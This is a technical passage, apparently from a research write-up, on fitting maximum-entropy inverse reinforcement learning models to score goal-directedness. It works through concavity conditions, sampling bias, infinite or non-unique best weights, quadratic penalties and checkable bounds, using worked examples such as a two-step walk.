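More data soon removes the problem in this example. If one of the three R runs had reached A and the agent had chosen θ there, the sample log-likelihood would have a single peak, at a positive θ. Under a policy that takes R 60% of the time, the probability of missing both states is 0.08 in 20 runs and 0.002 in 50 runs. But in an environment with thousands of rarely visited states, a sample will usually miss some of them.

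The two peaks have the same height, so the goal-directedness score is the same at both, and only the sign of the fitted reward depends on the starting point. A small change makes the score depend on it too. Suppose each run begins with an unrelated choice between rewards 0.01θ and 0, and the agent picks 0.01θ in three of the five runs. The score is then 0.024 nats at the right-hand peak and 0.016 at the left-hand one. Hill-climbing from θ = −3 stops at the left-hand peak and gives the lower score.

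### How much weight each state needs

The same calculation gives a general test. Let d(s) be the weight that a log-likelihood puts on decisions made in state s, and let L_d be the weighted total:

L_d(w) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) log π_w(a | s).

Substituting log π_w = Q − V and collecting the terms in each V(s′) gives

L_d(w) = w·Σ_{s,a} d(s) π(a | s) φ(s, a) − Σ_{s′} c(s′) V(s′),

c(s′) = d(s′) − γ Σ_{s,a} d(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

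Every V(s′) is convex in w, so L_d is concave if c(s′) ≥ 0 for every s′. This condition means that each state's weight is at least as large as the total discounted weight flowing into it from its predecessors. If the horizon is finite, the same state at two different steps counts as two states.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the two-step walk with the single feature "ends at +2", a log-likelihood that counts only the first step has c(+1) = −0.75. This log-likelihood curves upward for very negative w but still has only one peak, at w = log 5.

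For a sample, d and π are the recorded frequencies, and c(s′) compares the recorded visits to s′ with the number that the recorded actions would produce on average. Three choices of R produce 0.3 visits to A on average, but the five runs contain none. When γ = 1, the recorded and average visits at each step have the same total, so any mismatch means that at least one state has fewer recorded visits than the average. Almost every finite sample with random transitions therefore fails the condition. Whether this creates a false peak depends on how much downward curvature the other terms supply.

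With a discounted model, the condition tolerates some sampling error if the likelihood weights every recorded step equally. If the recorded actions should reach a state m times, the actual count is typically within about √m of m, and the condition allows a shortfall of (1 − γ)m. Each state therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − γ)² visits, which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

### Which scores meet the condition

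Even with unlimited data, concavity depends on how a score weights the states. In the table below, P_t(s′) is the probability that π is in s′ at step t, and V doesn't depend on the step.

| Weights | c(s′) | Concave? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted visits | P₀(s′) | Yes |
| Stationary visits | (1 − γ) d(s′) | Yes |
| Undiscounted visits over complete runs | P₀(s′) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} P_t(s′) | Yes |
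| Discounted visits, cut off after K steps | P₀(s′) − γ^K P_K(s′) | Not guaranteed |
| First decision only | P₀(s′) − γ P₁(s′) | Not guaranteed |
| Equal weight on every state | 1 − γ Σ_{s,a} π(a ∣ s) P(s′ ∣ s, a) | Only guaranteed if no inflow exceeds 1/γ |

Weighting states by discounted visits gives the formula of the previous section, in which only the starting states keep a V term. Stationary visits are the long-run fraction of time an agent that never stops spends in each state. They suit a long recording of a continuing process, and the resulting objective is 1 − γ times the discounted objective for an agent that starts from the stationary distribution.

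Researchers often combine an undiscounted likelihood with a discounted model, because the plain sum of log-probabilities is a proper log-likelihood and planning over a long horizon usually needs γ below 1. The combination is concave, but its gradient is no longer the difference between two sets of feature expectations. Each state s_t after the first adds a term −(1 − γ)V(s_t) to the log-likelihood, so the fit compares π's undiscounted features with a weighted sum of the model's discounted features, computed starting from every state that π visits. On the two-step walk with γ = 0.5, the best fit ends at +2 with probability 0.696, compared with 0.700 for π. The gap is small here, but a researcher who checks convergence by comparing feature expectations would find a mismatch even at the best fit.

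Troussard and colleagues have this mismatch, since their log-likelihood is undiscounted but their soft value iteration is discounted. The gradient they give, the difference in discounted features, is the gradient of a different function, w·(observed feature totals) − V(start). Their algorithm climbs this function, which is concave, so the misstatement about the likelihood does not stop it from converging.

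Cutting a recording short leaves the convex term γ^K E[V(s_K)] with a plus sign. With discounted weights, this term shrinks as the recording gets longer, and its coefficient is 0.007 for γ = 0.99 and 500 steps. With undiscounted weights it does not shrink, but repeated visits to the final state can outweigh it. In a deterministic environment, one long recording meets the condition for concavity if its final state is also its first, or if the agent passed through that state at least γ/(1 − γ) times in between (9 times for γ = 0.9). Setting V to zero at the cut-off also restores concavity, but it models an agent that knows when the recording will stop and cares about nothing afterwards.

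A score based only on the first decision is the extreme case of a short recording. If the agent in the five-run example takes R 60% of the time, this score has the same two peaks no matter how many runs the researcher records, because the likelihood leaves out every choice in A and A′.

Equal weights measure how well a reward predicts the policy across all states, but they don't guarantee concavity when many states lead to the same one. If the agent steps into a junction from all four neighbouring squares, the inflow is 4 and c is 1 − 4γ, which is negative for any γ above 0.25. Policies that head for a particular place create such inflows, so concavity is least likely to be guaranteed for the policies that a goal-directedness score is meant to detect. If the agent has no choices left once it reaches the destination, V there is linear in w and the negative c does not affect concavity.

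### Maximising a concave function instead

One way out is to drop the luck term and maximise the function that the algorithm of Troussard and colleagues climbs,

J(w) = w·f̄ − V̄(s₀),

where f̄ is the average feature total in the sample and V̄(s₀) is the average soft value of the recorded starting states. J is concave for any sample. In the five-run example, J has its only maximum at θ = 0.

However, J is not the sample log-likelihood, and chance events can distort it badly. Suppose an agent can buy a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning, and the only feature is a win. In five runs it buys four times and wins twice. The sample log-likelihood is 0.08w − log(1 + e^(0.1w)), which peaks at w ≈ 13.9, where the model buys 80% of the time. J is 0.4w − log(1 + e^(0.1w)), which rises without limit as w increases because no policy wins 40% of the time. If the true purchase rate is 80%, then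 in large samples the weight that maximizes J has 46 times the variance of the maximum-likelihood weight, because under J each win or loss counts as evidence about what the agent wants.

J's value can also be positive, so it cannot serve as a log-likelihood in a score. It is safer to use J only to find weights, and then compute the sample log-likelihood of the resulting policy. This log-likelihood is a lower bound on the sample's maximum over all weights.

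Econometricians have a different approach, the pseudo-likelihood. Aguirregabiria and Mira (1999), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, developed it for dynamic discrete choice models, which are the maximum-entropy model under another name. The usual method solves the agent's whole planning problem again for every trial value of the weights. Theirs works in passes:

1. Estimate the probability of each action in each state from the data.
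2. Compute the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will follow these estimated probabilities from the next step on.
3. Choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable given these values.
4. Replace the estimated probabilities with those of the fitted model, and return to step 2.

With a linear reward, the values in step 2 have the form w·z(s, a) + e(s, a), where z is the feature total that follows from action a under the estimated probabilities and e is the discounted entropy of the later choices. Neither depends on w. Each recorded action therefore contributes a linear function minus a log-sum-exp of linear functions, which is concave for any sample and any state weights. The proof needs no cancellation between steps. Dearing and Blevins (2021), in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, describe each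 pass as a set of linear equations followed by a small, strictly concave problem with a unique solution. Their 2019 draft contrasts this with maximising the likelihood over weights and values together, which is a large, constrained, non-concave problem.

The method depends on good estimates in step 1. The five runs contain no choices in A or A′, so a researcher would have to guess the probabilities there. If the guess is one half for each option, the pseudo-likelihood doesn't depend on θ. Aguirregabiria and Mira used 500 simulated datasets to measure the effect of poor estimates. Each dataset had 5,000 observations of decisions about replacing bus engines. The table shows the average error in one of the two reward parameters, as a percentage of its true value.

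| Initial probabilities | One pass | Two passes | Maximum likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated from the data | 17.1% | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Random numbers | 724% | 13.1% | 11.4% |

Two passes gave estimates nearly as good as maximum likelihood, even when the first pass started from random numbers. Aguirregabiria and Mira also prove that, in large samples, the estimate from every pass is as precise as maximum likelihood if the initial estimates are consistent.

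That proof assumes that the agent is soft-optimal for some reward in the family. A goal-directedness score is usually computed without this assumption, and then a single pass can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. For the two-step walk with the feature "ends at +2", one pass with the exact probabilities of π gives w ≈ 1.52 and a score of 0.399 nats, but the correct values are 1.95 and 0.446. The first pass computes the value of the step to +1 from what π does there, whereas the soft-optimal model computes it from what a soft-optimal agent would do. A second pass gives w ≈ 1.97 and a score of 0.446.

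Repeating the passes until they converge brings back the original difficulty. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that if the passes converge, they end at a point where the gradient of the sample likelihood is zero. They assume that there is only one such point, so that it must be the maximum, and note that without this assumption there may be several local maxima. Although each pass is a concave problem, the sequence of passes may therefore miss the global maximum. Dearing and Blevins report that in games with several players the sequence may not approach the true values at all, and their own estimator is designed to fix this. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) extends the sequential method to data from markets whose types the researcher cannot observe.

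The pseudo-likelihood also needs transition probabilities. Kang warns that when the researcher has to estimate them, errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps and become severe in high-dimensional state spaces. Estimated transitions have one advantage for the ordinary likelihood. If they equal the frequencies in the recordings, the recorded visits match the model's average by construction. For complete runs in which every step has equal weight, c(s′) is then never negative and the sample log-likelihood is concave. The drawback is that the model assigns zero probability to any outcome missing from the sample. In the five-run example, R would always end the run under the estimated transitions, so L and R would be equally good and the score would be zero.

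### Fitted scores are too high on average

A global maximum of the sample log-likelihood still overstates the score on average, because the weights are fitted partly to noise in the sample. For any fixed w, the sample log-likelihood is an unbiased estimate of L(w). Its maximum over w is at least as high as its value at the true best weights, and usually higher, so it is biased upward as an estimate of the maximum of L.

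To find the size of the bias, let w* be the true best weights, n the number of independent runs and d the number of weights that the data can determine. Near w*, the sample log-likelihood per run is approximately a quadratic with curvature −H, where H is minus the Hessian of L. Its gradient at w* is not exactly zero but a random vector with mean zero and covariance C/n, where C is the covariance of a single run's gradient. A quadratic with gradient u and curvature −H peaks ½ uᵀH⁻¹u above its value at w*. The average of this gain is

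trace(H⁻¹C) / (2n).

If π is soft-optimal for w*, then C = H by a standard property of likelihoods, and the bias is d/(2n). Otherwise, the bias is still upward but can be larger or smaller than d/(2n).

MacDermott and colleagues say that replacing the expectation over π with an average over n recorded trajectories gives an "unbiased and consistent" estimate of MEG. The estimate is consistent, since its bias disappears as n grows, but it is not unbiased. The average is unbiased for each fixed value of the rationality parameter β, but MEG is a maximum over β, and taking the maximum introduces bias. With a known utility function, β is the only fitted parameter, so the bias is about 1/(2n).

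After a single recorded move, every mouse scores the maximum of 0.69 nats, because either β = ∞ or β = −∞ predicts that move perfectly. For a mouse that chooses at random, the true score is 0, but the average score from ten recorded moves is 0.053, close to the predicted 0.05. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the true score is 0.19, but the average score from 20 moves is about 0.21 or 0.22.

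With more weights, the bias can exceed the score. An agent that acts at random, fitted with 64 weights on 100 runs, would score roughly 0.3 nats per run. Because the bias grows with d, comparing reward families on the same recordings favours the larger family even if its extra features are unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

Subtracting d/(2n) removes most of the bias when the model is approximately right. One can also fit the weights on some of the runs and compute the score on the rest. This held-out score is too low on average, by about d/(2m) for m fitting runs, because weights fitted to one sample are never better than w* in expectation on new runs. The true score should therefore lie, on average, between the fitted score and the held-out score.

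## Whether the best fit exists and is unique

A guarantee of a "global fit" can mean that the likelihood has a well-defined best value, that some weights attain it, or that only one set of weights does. L(w) is a sum of log-probabilities, which are never positive, so its best value is always well defined as a least upper bound, or supremum. The goal-directedness score is this supremum minus L(0). Concavity does not guarantee that any weights attain the supremum, or that only one set does.

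### When some weights attain the best value

The set M of feature expectations that policies can achieve in the environment is convex. Its relative interior consists of the points that are not on its edge within the smallest flat space that contains M. For example, a triangle drawn on paper has no interior in three-dimensional space, but its relative interior is the region inside its three sides.

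L attains its maximum exactly when μ(π) lies in the relative interior of M. This is Barndorff-Nielsen's criterion, which *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) proves for models whose probabilities are normalised exponentials of weighted sums. The path probabilities on the two-step walk have this form. For random transitions, the criterion follows from the gradient formula.

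When w moves in a fixed direction u, the slope of L is u·μ(π) − u·μ(π_w), which is the return of π minus the return of the model policy π_w, both measured with u as the reward.

- If μ(π) is on the edge of M, there is a reward u for which π is optimal and some other policies are not. With finite weights, the model gives every action a positive probability, so it sometimes acts suboptimally under u. The slope is therefore positive at every w, and L has no maximum.
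- If μ(π) is in the relative interior, π is suboptimal for every u that gives different policies different returns. Far enough along u, the model earns more than π and the slope turns negative. L therefore eventually falls in every direction in which it changes at all, and a concave function with this property attains its maximum.

The weights therefore go to infinity exactly when π is optimal for some reward in the family, excluding rewards under which all policies do equally well. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) uses the same geometry. An optimal policy maximises a linear function over M, so it lies on the boundary, and interior points look suboptimal under any reward.

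A deterministic policy's feature expectation often lies on the boundary too, but not always. Suppose a walker always steps right and then left, and the only feature is its final position. The feature expectation is 0, in the middle of the achievable range from −2 to 2. The best-fitting weight is therefore 0, so the model steps at random and the score is 0, even though the walker is predictable.

### Three features on the two-step walk

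A policy can look noisy and still lie on the boundary, as in the walk from the earlier sections. There the policy takes the paths RR, RL, LL and LR with probabilities 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 and 0. Let the features be "ends at +2", "ends at −2" and "visits +1", with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The feature expectations are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.75. Every path except LR either visits +1 or ends at −2, and none does both. The expectations of these two features sum to 1, so any policy that matches them must avoid LR. The policy is optimal for the reward with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = w₃ = 1.

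Three weights are enough to match any set of positive probabilities for the four paths. The supremum of L is therefore −0.746, the value a perfect prediction would achieve, and the score is 0.640 nats. No finite weights attain this supremum, because the model always gives LR positive probability.

RL and LR differ only in whether they visit +1, so the model makes RL e^(w₃) times as probable as LR. For a given w₃, the best choice of the other weights matches the probabilities of RR and LL exactly and leaves 0.05 for RL and LR to share. L then falls short of the supremum by

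0.05 log(1 + e^(−w₃)).

| Shortfall (nats) | Ends at +2 (w₁) | Ends at −2 (w₂) | Visits +1 (w₃) | Model probability of LR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2.84 | 3.32 | 1.51 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 2.66 | 5.53 | 3.90 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 2.64 | 7.83 | 6.21 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 2.64 | 10.13 | 8.52 | 0.00001 |

Each further factor of ten adds about log 10 ≈ 2.3 to w₂ and w₃, while w₁ settles at log 14. The preferences someone reads from the weights will therefore depend on when the optimiser stopped. The weight on ending at −2 is slightly larger than the weight on ending at +2 in the first row and almost four times as large in the last row, but the score barely changes between those two rows.

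Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, describes this situation in general. The estimated parameters are "infinitely wrong", but the maximised log-likelihood is nearly correct. He also shows that the model converges to the original model conditioned on the impossible outcomes not happening, which he calls the limiting conditional model. According to *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018), standard software can easily fit this limiting model. On the walk, this means deleting LR and fitting the other three paths. The feature "visits +1" is then unnecessary, and w₁ = log 14 and w₂ = log 5 give exactly −0.746. The data can determine only two weights in the limiting model, so a score fitted to n runs is biased upward by about 2/(2n) instead of 3/(2n).

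A finite sample can lie on the boundary even if the policy does not. If the agent took LR in 1% of runs, 37% of samples of 100 runs would not contain it, and the weights fitted to those samples would be infinite. Fienberg and Rinaldo (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models*, trace missing maxima in tables of counts to zero counts of this kind, and consider missing maxima very likely in large, sparse tables. Software may not warn the user. One of Geyer's examples fits a model with 64 parameters to a table of 128 cells, and the statistics program R reported an ordinary fit although the true maximum was at infinity.

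### Infinite rationality in MEG

MEG's rationality parameter β can go to infinity in the same way. MacDermott and colleagues remark that if the best β is ∞ or −∞, their algorithm converges to the score, which is still finite, but never reaches it. The best β is infinite whenever π is optimal or anti-optimal for a utility that it can affect. In one of their two experiments, they score only optimal policies, so this case is not rare.

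Their proof describes the policy at β = ∞ as choosing uniformly among the best actions. This is correct for a single decision but not in general. One counterexample is the utility for which the walk's policy is optimal, which gives 1 for visiting +1 and 1 for ending at −2. As β grows, the soft-optimal policy approaches a probability of 1/3 for each of RR, RL and LL, so it first steps right with probability 2/3. Both first steps can lead to the maximum utility, but there are two ways to reach it after stepping right and only one after stepping left. The score is log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 nats. A policy that chose uniformly among the best actions would have lower entropy and a score of only 0.17 nats. The algorithm approaches the correct limit, so the error matters only to someone who codes β = ∞ as a special case.

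### How slowly gradient ascent gets there

Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, has the same problem when the data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after t steps of gradient descent the weights have grown like log t and the loss has fallen like 1/t. The direction of the weights converges far more slowly than the loss. Its error is about 1/log t for almost all datasets, so halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

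The mouse that always finds the cheese is a separable problem with one example. The walk is a mixture, since w₁ and w₂ − w₃ have finite best values while w₂ + w₃ grows without bound. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) analyse such mixtures in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*. They show that gradient descent converges to the finite best values and follows a ray to infinity in the remaining directions. With a constant step size, the gap between the loss and its infimum after t steps is at most of order (log t)²/t. On the walk, gradient ascent with step size 1 leaves the log-likelihood about 2/t nats below its supremum, so it needs about 2,000 steps to come within 0.001 nats and 20,000 to come within 0.0001. Newton's method adds about 1 to w₂ and w₃ at each step, so it reduces the shortfall tenfold in two or three steps.

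Larger gradient steps can also reduce the loss faster. For separable data, Gong and Li (2026) prove in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that a constant step size of 1/ε brings the loss down to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), though the loss may rise and fall along the way. The classical guarantee for small steps grows roughly as 1/ε. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that step sizes adapted to the current loss can reach an arbitrarily small loss in a number of steps that depends only on how widely the data are separated. Adaptive step sizes that make the loss fall at every step cannot achieve this.

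These guarantees do not cover the walk, because part of its optimum is finite. Gong and Li point out that on non-separable data, large steps can lead to a cycle instead of convergence. Using Newton's method or fitting the limiting model is safer for a score.

### Flat directions

Even when some weights attain the maximum, others may attain it too. A similar result holds in constrained reinforcement learning, where *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that optimal Lagrange multipliers exist if some policy satisfies every constraint with strict inequality, but need not be unique.

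Any two weight vectors that maximise L give the same model policy in every state the agent can reach, and so the same score. To prove this, let u be their difference. L is concave, so it is constant on the line between them and its second derivative along u is zero there. By the Hessian formula, this second derivative is minus a sum of expected variances, so each variance must be zero. Adding u to the weights therefore changes the Q-values of all actions in a reachable state by the same amount. V also changes by that amount, so Q − V and the policy stay the same. Geyer proves the corresponding result for exponential families and calls the non-uniqueness at worst a computational nuisance.

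Such a u is a flat direction, and it is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. Flat directions have several common sources.

- **Constants.** If the walk's features are indicators of the end points −2, 0 and +2, every path ends at exactly one of them, so adding the same number to all three weights changes nothing. A constant reward per step is flat only if all runs have the same length. Otherwise it pays the agent for making the run longer or shorter.
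- **Potential shaping.** Choose any function Φ of the state and add Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward. Kang shows that Q(s, a) then rises by Φ(s) for every action, so the policy is unchanged. On the walk, paying the agent for reaching +1 and charging it the same amount for its next step leaves the total reward of every path as it was.
- **Redundant features.** If one feature is a route's length in miles and another is its length in kilometres, raising one weight can offset lowering the other.

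Shaping is a flat direction of the likelihood only if the features can express the added reward. With one weight per state-action pair and γ below 1, they can express any shaping reward. Kang cites a proof that shaping is then the only ambiguity, so there is one flat direction for each state. If rewards depend only on the state, the features can't express most shaping, and the transitions determine whether they can express any beyond a constant.

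The likelihood changes with the scale of the reward. Doubling the weights makes a soft-optimal policy choose the better actions more often, even though scale never changes an optimal policy, as Gleave and Toyer note. The data therefore determine the scale unless the features have no effect on behaviour.

Flat directions don't affect predictions in the same environment, but they matter if someone uses the fitted reward in a different one. For example, if a new version of the walk lets the agent stop at +1, an agent rewarded for arriving there can avoid the later penalty, so the two reward functions lead to different behaviour.

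The ambiguity can be removed without lowering the score. One way is to drop redundant features until no redundant ones remain. When each state-action pair has its own reward, another way is to set the reward of one chosen action in each state to zero, a convention Kang describes from econometrics. This makes the answer unique without excluding any policy, although the fitted reward is correct only if the assumed zeros are. Gradient ascent also leads to a single answer if it starts at w = 0 and a maximum exists. Because it never moves along a flat direction, it converges to the maximiser with the smallest norm.

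### What a quadratic penalty does to the score

The usual fix is to maximise L(w) − (λ/2)‖w‖² for some small positive λ. The penalty makes the objective strictly concave and makes it fall to −∞ as the weights grow in any direction, so exactly one set of weights maximises it. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) uses this penalty for separable data, where the loss has a finite minimiser only with the penalty.

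At the new maximum, μ(π) − μ(π_w) = λw, so the model no longer matches the features. On the three-feature walk, λ = 0.01 gives weights of 2.34, 2.07 and 0.81. The model takes LR with probability 0.029, and the score falls from 0.640 to 0.608 nats. This score uses only the log-likelihood, and including the penalty term would lower it further.

The penalty also makes the score depend on the units of the features. Suppose the only feature is "ends at +2", which has an unpenalised score of 0.446, and let λ = 0.1. The table shows the effect of setting the feature to 10, 1 or 0.1 when the walk ends at +2.

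| Feature value at +2 | Reward for ending at +2 | Score (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.94 | 0.446 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.407 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.020 |

The behaviour and the set of available rewards are the same in all three rows. A small feature needs a large weight to have any effect, so the penalty suppresses it. MEG's maximum over β is meant to remove this dependence on units, and a penalty on the weights reintroduces it. With one feature, multiplying the fitted weight by the best β restores 0.446 in every row. When there are several features, this corrects the overall scale but not the distorted proportions between the weights.

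A quadratic penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights. Fienberg and Rinaldo warn that when the maximum does not exist, a prior only substitutes its own information for what the data lack. On the walk, the likelihood keeps rising as w₂ and w₃ grow, so their fitted values are finite only because of the penalty and depend on λ. For a score, it is best to use the penalty only as a numerical aid and to reduce λ until the unpenalised log-likelihood stops rising, since that log-likelihood converges to its supremum as λ goes to zero.

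## What a global fit gives a goal-directedness score

When rewards are linear, a goal-directedness score depends only on the policy's feature expectations, the environment and the choice of features. The optimiser's starting point and random seed don't affect the score once the search converges, because the likelihood has no local maximum below the global one. Two researchers who score the same policy with the same features and environment should therefore get the same number. If they don't, at least one of them has a bug or stopped the search too early. The model built on ordinary Q-values doesn't guarantee this agreement. In the earlier example, it could return 0.051 or 0.074 nats for the same policy, depending on where the search began.

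The score also doesn't depend on how someone codes the features. Measuring a route in kilometres instead of miles, or replacing two features with their sum and difference, leaves the set of available rewards unchanged.

Concavity removes only the variation in the score that comes from the search. It doesn't resolve Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, because someone still has to choose the features.

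### The score as a drop in entropy

Suppose that every run has the same number of decisions and every state offers the same number of actions. By the duality result, the best log-likelihood L(w*) equals −H(π*), where π* is the soft-optimal policy at the best weights w* and also the most random policy that matches π's feature expectations. Uniformly random action has an expected log-likelihood of −H(uniform) on any behaviour. Subtracting gives

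score = H(uniform) − H(π*).

The score is therefore the amount of randomness an agent must give up to reach those feature expectations. If no finite weights attain the maximum, the identity holds in the limit.

The same quantities divide π's total predictability into two parts:

H(uniform) − H(π) = [H(uniform) − H(π*)] + [H(π*) − H(π)].

The left side is the gain of a perfect predictor over random guessing. The first bracket is the score, the part that some reward in the family explains. The second bracket is the unexplained part. Replacing H(π*) with −L(w*) turns it into

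E_π[ Σ_t γ^t log( π(a_t | s_t) / π*(a_t | s_t) ) ],

a discounted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences from π to the fitted model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model agrees with π in every state that π visits.

On the two-step walk with the feature "ends at +2", the score accounts for 0.446 of the total 0.640 nats and leaves 0.194 unexplained.

Zeng and colleagues write L(w) as −H(π) minus a shortfall, the amount by which π's expected reward plus causal entropy falls below the best possible under the reward w. They derive this for rewards that depend only on the state, but the algebra is the same for state-action rewards. The unexplained part is therefore the smallest shortfall that π has under any reward in the family. On the walk with w = log 7, the best possible value is log 10 ≈ 2.303. The policy achieves 1.362 in reward and 0.746 in entropy, for a total of 2.108, so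 its shortfall is 0.194.

If runs differ in length, the score can be negative, which should never happen. Take an agent that either ends the run at once for a reward of 0 or goes on to a second choice between rewards θ and 0. If it acts uniformly at random, the best θ gives a log-likelihood of −1.082, while the uniform policy gives −1.040, so the score is −0.04. The soft-optimal model is biased towards longer runs because they offer more choices and so more entropy, and no θ makes its policy uniform. Letting finished runs continue until the horizon in an idle state, with the usual number of actions, fixes this. MEG avoids the problem because its definition fixes the number of decisions.

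### Bounds that anyone can check

A reader can check a reported score against two bounds without repeating the search. The score is the maximum, over all weights w, of L(w) minus the log-likelihood of random action, so this difference at any w is a lower bound. The upper bound is H(uniform) − H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy.

Another policy with the same feature expectations as π can often tighten the upper bound. Any such policy π′ has the same L(w) as π at every w, and no model can predict π′ better than π′ itself does, so the score is at most H(uniform) − H(π′). On the walk, an agent that steps right with probability √0.7 ≈ 0.837 at every position also ends at +2 with probability 0.7. Its entropy is 0.890, which gives an upper bound of 0.496 on the score without any fitting.

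The gradient provides another upper bound if the family limits the size of the weights. A concave function lies below each of its tangent planes, so if every allowed weight vector has length at most B,

score ≤ L(w) − L(0) + B‖∇L(w)‖ − w·∇L(w).

Suppose a search on the walk stops at w = 1.9 and the family allows weights up to 3. The slope there is 0.0097, so the score must lie between 0.4456 and 0.4563. Its true value is 0.4458.

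A small gradient guarantees that the fit is close to the maximum only if the weights are bounded. If the feature equals 0.01 instead of 1 when the walk ends at +2, the slope at w = 0 is only 0.0045. Software with a loose stopping rule would report convergence and a score of 0, although the correct score is still 0.446, at a weight of about 195.

These bounds also turn general convergence guarantees into guarantees about the score. The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues alternates one improvement of the model policy with one gradient step on the reward, so it doesn't have to solve the planning problem at every step. It estimates each gradient from one recorded trajectory and one simulated one. They prove that the average squared gradient after K steps is at most of order 1/√K. If the weights have length at most B, the score is at most 2B‖∇L(w)‖ above the current value, so halving this guaranteed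 gap takes about 16 times as many steps. Actual convergence may be much faster.

The lower bound is valid only if the model policy is soft-optimal for the reported weights. A partly trained policy might predict π well without corresponding to any reward in the family. By an inequality from the same proof, if every soft Q-value is within δ of its correct value, every log-probability is within 2δ of its correct value. For a run of T undiscounted decisions, subtracting 2δT from the log-likelihood therefore restores a valid lower bound.

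### Adding features can only raise the score

If one family of rewards contains another, the larger family's best fit is at least as good. In terms of entropy, each additional feature adds a constraint on π*, which cannot raise the highest achievable entropy. The table shows this for the walk, with path probabilities in the order RR, RL, LR, LL.

| Features | Path probabilities under π* | Entropy of π* | Score | Share of the ceiling |
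| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final position | 0.526, 0.199, 0.199, 0.076 | 1.176 | 0.210 | 33% |
| Ends at +2 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.940 | 0.446 | 70% |
| All three end points | 0.70, 0.025, 0.025, 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.606 | 95% |
| End points and "visits +1" | 0.70, 0.05, 0, 0.25 | 0.746 | 0.640 | 100% |

The models in the first two rows are not nested, since neither feature can reproduce the other. Both features are combinations of the three end-point indicators, so the score in the third row must be at least as high as either. With a reward for each end point, the model fits everything except how the agent returns to 0. The agent always returns through +1, but the model splits those runs evenly between RL and LR, which lowers the score by 0.05 log 2 ≈ 0.035 nats.

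The ordering applies to exact scores. In finite samples, extra features also add upward bias, and a search that stops early may give the larger family a lower score. The second error is easy to detect because the weights fitted to the smaller family can also be used in the larger one, as a starting point at least as good as the smaller family's fit.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result for outcomes at different distances in the future. If an agent's decisions affect later variables T only through intermediate variables S, then the agent's MEG with respect to T is at most its MEG with respect to S. The proof replaces any utility over T with its expected value given S, which leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. They conclude that an agent directed towards outcomes next week must also be directed towards outcomes tomorrow.

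For example, a light might come on after the walk with probability 0.9 if the walk ended at +2, 0.5 if it ended at 0 and 0.1 if it ended at −2. The probability of light is 0.5 plus 0.2 times the final position, so rewards for light have the same score as the feature "final position", 0.210. Rewards on the end points themselves have a score of 0.606. A researcher who looks only at distant consequences may therefore miss much of the evidence.

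### MEG's algorithm for a known utility

When the utility function U is known, MacDermott and colleagues search only over the rationality parameter β. Their Algorithm 1 repeats three steps:

1. Use soft value iteration to find the soft-optimal policy for the current β.
2. Subtract the expected utility of this policy from that of π.
3. Multiply the difference by a learning rate and add it to β.

The difference in step 2 is the gradient of the log-likelihood. This is the linear case with a single feature, U, and a single weight, β, so the log-likelihood is concave in β. U can be any function of the states, including the output of a neural network, as long as it stays fixed while β is fitted.

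For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, with utilities of +1 and −1, the difference is 0.6 − tanh β. Starting from β = 0 with a learning rate of 1, the algorithm's next four values are 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.69, which approach the solution log 2 ≈ 0.693.

The entropy identity shows that this score depends on π only through its expected utility. The score is the entropy of random action minus the highest entropy that any policy can have at π's expected utility. This helps explain one of their experiments in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 nats when the goal was a single square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when the goal was extended to two, three and four squares. A larger goal is easier to reach, so an agent can do equally well while acting more randomly, which lowers the score, although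 the score rose between three and four squares.

In another experiment, a policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 nats. This policy makes mistakes anywhere, even next to the cliff, while a soft-optimal agent makes most of its mistakes where they lose little utility. The soft-optimal agent can therefore be much more random at the same expected utility, which is a likely reason for the low score.

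### Merging β with the weights

If U is unknown but belongs to a linear family θ·φ, the search has to cover both β and θ. MacDermott and colleagues prove that only their product matters, so the simplest method is to set w = βθ and maximise L(w), which is concave.

If β and θ are treated as separate unknowns, the concavity is lost because L(βθ) contains their products. With w = βθ, the gradient with respect to β is θ·∇L(w), and the gradient with respect to θ is β∇L(w). Both can be zero even when ∇L(w) is not, for example at β = 0 and θ = 0.

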